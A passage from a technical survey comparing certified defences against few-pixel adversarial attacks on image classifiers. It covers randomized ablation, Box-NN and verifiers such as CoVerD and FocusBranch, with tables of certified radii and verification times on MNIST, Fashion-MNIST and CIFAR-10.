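Pal and colleagues compared median certified radii on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of grey 28-by-28 images of clothing:

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized ablation, majority condition | 8 | 16 |
| Randomized ablation, margin condition | 10 | not reported |
| FPA, ordinary vote | 9 | not reported |
| FPA, run-off | 12 | not reported |
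| Box-NN | 13 | 22 |

Box-NN's one-pixel lead over FPA on MNIST could disappear if Box-NN's radii left out ties. Its six-pixel lead on Fashion-MNIST is too large to disappear this way, but there it is compared only with the weakest of the ablation certificates. Some ablation settings certified more images than Box-NN at small radii, so Box-NN's advantage is against larger attacks.

Pal and colleagues report no results for colour photographs and say that boxes are harder to learn on more complicated datasets. A likely reason is that MNIST digits are centred and similar in size, so each pixel has a fairly predictable value within a class. A dog can appear anywhere in a photograph and in many colours, so a box wide enough to hold many photographs of dogs would probably also hold many photographs of other things.

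Two years later, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) described the classifiers from this line of work as "not readily scalable to modern datasets" in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*. René Vidal is an author of both papers. The newer method passes each image through a pretrained network and models the outputs for each class as a Gaussian distribution. It works on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but its certificates are for l2 distance, so they do not extend Box-NN's sparse guarantee to photographs.

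### Why few-pixel attacks are hard to verify

A verifier for sparse attacks has to cover every set of pixels an attacker could change and every value those pixels could take. An MNIST image has 1.6 × 10¹⁰ sets of four pixels, 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five and 3.2 × 10¹⁴ sets of six.

The shape of the problem causes a second difficulty. Many verifiers use bound propagation, which encloses each nonlinear step of the network between two linear functions. Every neuron then has lower and upper limits that are weighted sums of the pixel values. If the lower limit on the difference between the correct label's score and each rival's score is above zero for all allowed inputs, no allowed attack can succeed.

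Bound propagation suits convex sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their members. The set of images a sparse attacker can reach is not convex. For example, an attacker who can change one pixel of a black two-pixel image can reach (1, 0) and (0, 1), but not their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5). A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull, the smallest convex set containing it, so a proof by bound propagation has to cover the whole hull.

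Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, worked out the shape of this hull. Each pixel's fraction is the distance it has moved divided by the distance available in that direction. Brightening a pixel from 0.2 to 0.6 uses half of the available 0.8, and darkening it from 0.2 to 0.1 uses half of the available 0.2. With a budget of t pixels, the hull contains every image with valid pixel values whose fractions add up to at most t. For colour images, each pixel's fraction is the largest among its three channels.

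The hull for five pixels includes images in which all 784 MNIST pixels move by 0.6% of their available distance. The proof has to cover these images even though no five-pixel attacker could produce them.

The lowest value of a weighted sum over the hull is easy to compute. The verifier works out how much each pixel could lower the sum on its own and subtracts the t largest amounts. In an example from the paper, a neuron computes 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃, inputs range from −1 to 1, and the original input (−0.3, 0, 0.65) gives 3.95. The attacker can change two inputs:

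| Set that the verifier uses | Amount subtracted | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| All three inputs free to change | 1.4 + 3 + 11.55 | −12 |
| Convex hull for two changes | 3 + 11.55 | −10.6 |
| Limit on the sum of the fractions, but not on the values | 2 × 11.55 | −19.15 |

In the small network built around this neuron, the first method gives a lower bound of −1 on the final output and the hull gives 0.05, so only the hull proves that the output is positive. When there are many pixels, the set in the last row has almost the same volume as the hull, but its bounds are much looser because it allows one input to change by twice the possible amount.

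Even with the hull, bound propagation rarely succeeds on a whole image. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested it against one-pixel attacks on eight networks. It verified 94 of the 97 robust images on a fully connected MNIST network and 36 of 95 on a small convolutional one. It verified none on the largest MNIST network or on any Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10 network.

### Covering every set of pixels

Verifiers avoid checking every set of t pixels separately by grouping the pixels into overlapping blocks, so that every such set lies inside at least one block. If no change to the pixels in a block can alter the label, neither can a change to any t of them. For example, seven pixels have 21 pairs, but seven blocks of three can cover every pair.

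*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) presents CoVerD, a verifier that chooses the blocks to minimise the expected running time. In one run against four-pixel attacks on MNIST, it chose 292,561 blocks of about 34 pixels each. Blocks of about 41 pixels would have cut the number to 137,561, but bound propagation succeeded on only 66% of blocks that size, compared with 94% at 34 pixels. CoVerD splits a block that fails into smaller ones, and passes any failing block of only t pixels to an exact solver. The MNIST run took 659,326 calls to the bound-propagation program and 23.5 minutes on eight graphics cards. On average, CoVerD was 2.8 times faster than its predecessor, Calzone, at proving robustness to four-pixel attacks, and 5.1 times faster for five-pixel attacks.

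CoVerD lets all the pixels in a block change at once, although the attacker can change only t of them. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen added this limit by using the hull within each block, which lets larger blocks pass. The table gives the minutes needed for the first test image, along with the slowest of the ten images that each network was tested on, counting only robust images:

| Network | Changed pixels | CoVerD | CoVerD with hull | Slowest image with hull |
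|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 4 | 24.3 | 3.4 | 74.4 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 5 | 15.1 | 3.5 | 128.0 |
| MNIST, ConvSmallPGD | 6 | 47.3 | 9.9 | 193.5 |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 3 | 22.9 | 18.6 | 216.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ConvMedPGD | 4 | 17.5 | 4.4 | 40.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmallPGD | 3 | 41.4 | 28.3 | 157.8 |

On the hardest tests for each network, the gain ranged from 1.24 to 7.07 times, with a geometric mean of 3.16. These times are also for eight graphics cards.

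*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) added another way to divide the problem. Its verifier can assume that one pixel is among those changed and bound the effect of the other changed pixels. If the proof succeeds, the verifier can skip every larger set that includes that pixel. If it fails, the verifier assumes that a second pixel has also changed, then a third. FocusBranch first samples to estimate whether this method or covering blocks will be faster.

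Deng and colleagues compared the three verifiers on 11 networks with a limit of 30 minutes per image. Of the 740 cases with no known five-pixel attack, FocusBranch verified 641, CoVerD with the hull 375, and CoVerD alone 100. Part of the gain comes from processing many cases together on the graphics card, especially for convolutional networks. Successful five-pixel proofs took an average of 75 seconds for fully connected networks and 151 seconds for convolutional ones. With six pixels, FocusBranch verified 367 of 646 cases.

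### How verification compares with ablation

Deng and colleagues left out images with a known attack, so their success rates are not certified accuracies. But they also report how many images they verified for each network, and they started from 100 test images for nine MNIST networks, so we can calculate median certified radii for those nine. The median is 5 pixels for seven of the networks, 4 for one, and at least 6, the largest budget tested, for the other.

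These medians are well below the 8 to 10 pixels of randomized ablation, even though verification uses the network's weights and hides no pixels. Even a perfect verifier could certify at most 46 to 68 of the 100 images against six-pixel attacks, depending on which of the nine networks it checked, because the other images were misclassified or had a known attack of that size. Randomized ablation certifies at least half of the MNIST test set against 10 pixels. It does better because it replaces the network with a vote that is harder to attack, instead of measuring the robustness the network already has, as verification does.

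Ablation certificates are less precise because they ignore the network's weights. The true median robustness of the ablation defence on MNIST is known only to lie between 8 and 31 pixels. For three-pixel attacks, FocusBranch settled all but two of the 954 cases with no known attack, so the true robustness of these small networks to such attacks is almost fully known.

| | Randomized ablation | Box-NN | Direct verification |
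|---|---|---|---|
| Median radius on MNIST | 8 to 10 | 13 | 4 to at least 6 |
| Largest model or data tested | ResNet50 on ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 34,688 neurons |
| Certainty | Stated confidence, such as 99.9% | Certain | Certain if the exact solver is correct |
| Cost of a certificate | 11,000 to 100,000 forward passes | One distance per box | Under a second to hours |
| Original network kept | No | No | Yes |

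Keeping the original network also preserves its clean accuracy and speed. A user can verify a sample of images before deployment and then label each new image with a single forward pass, while an ablation classifier must take a vote for each one. But a user who wants a certificate for every new image must wait for the verifier each time.

Model size is the main obstacle to verification. On the network with 34,688 neurons, FocusBranch was tested only against three-pixel attacks, and it verified eight of nine images in an average of 13 minutes. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen note that their bounds could also apply to text if the network represents each word separately, but Deng and colleagues leave language models to future work.

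The published CIFAR-10 tests differ too much to rank the methods. Box-NN has no CIFAR-10 result, and FocusBranch was tested with three changed pixels on only ten images, four of which it verified. Calzone's exact results allow a rough comparison with randomized ablation for one-pixel attacks. Calzone found 61 of 100 images robust on a small convolutional network, while Jia and colleagues certified 74.6% of 500 images with randomized ablation, but probably on a much larger network. A fair test would compare a verified ordinary network with an ablation classifier of the same architecture on the same images.
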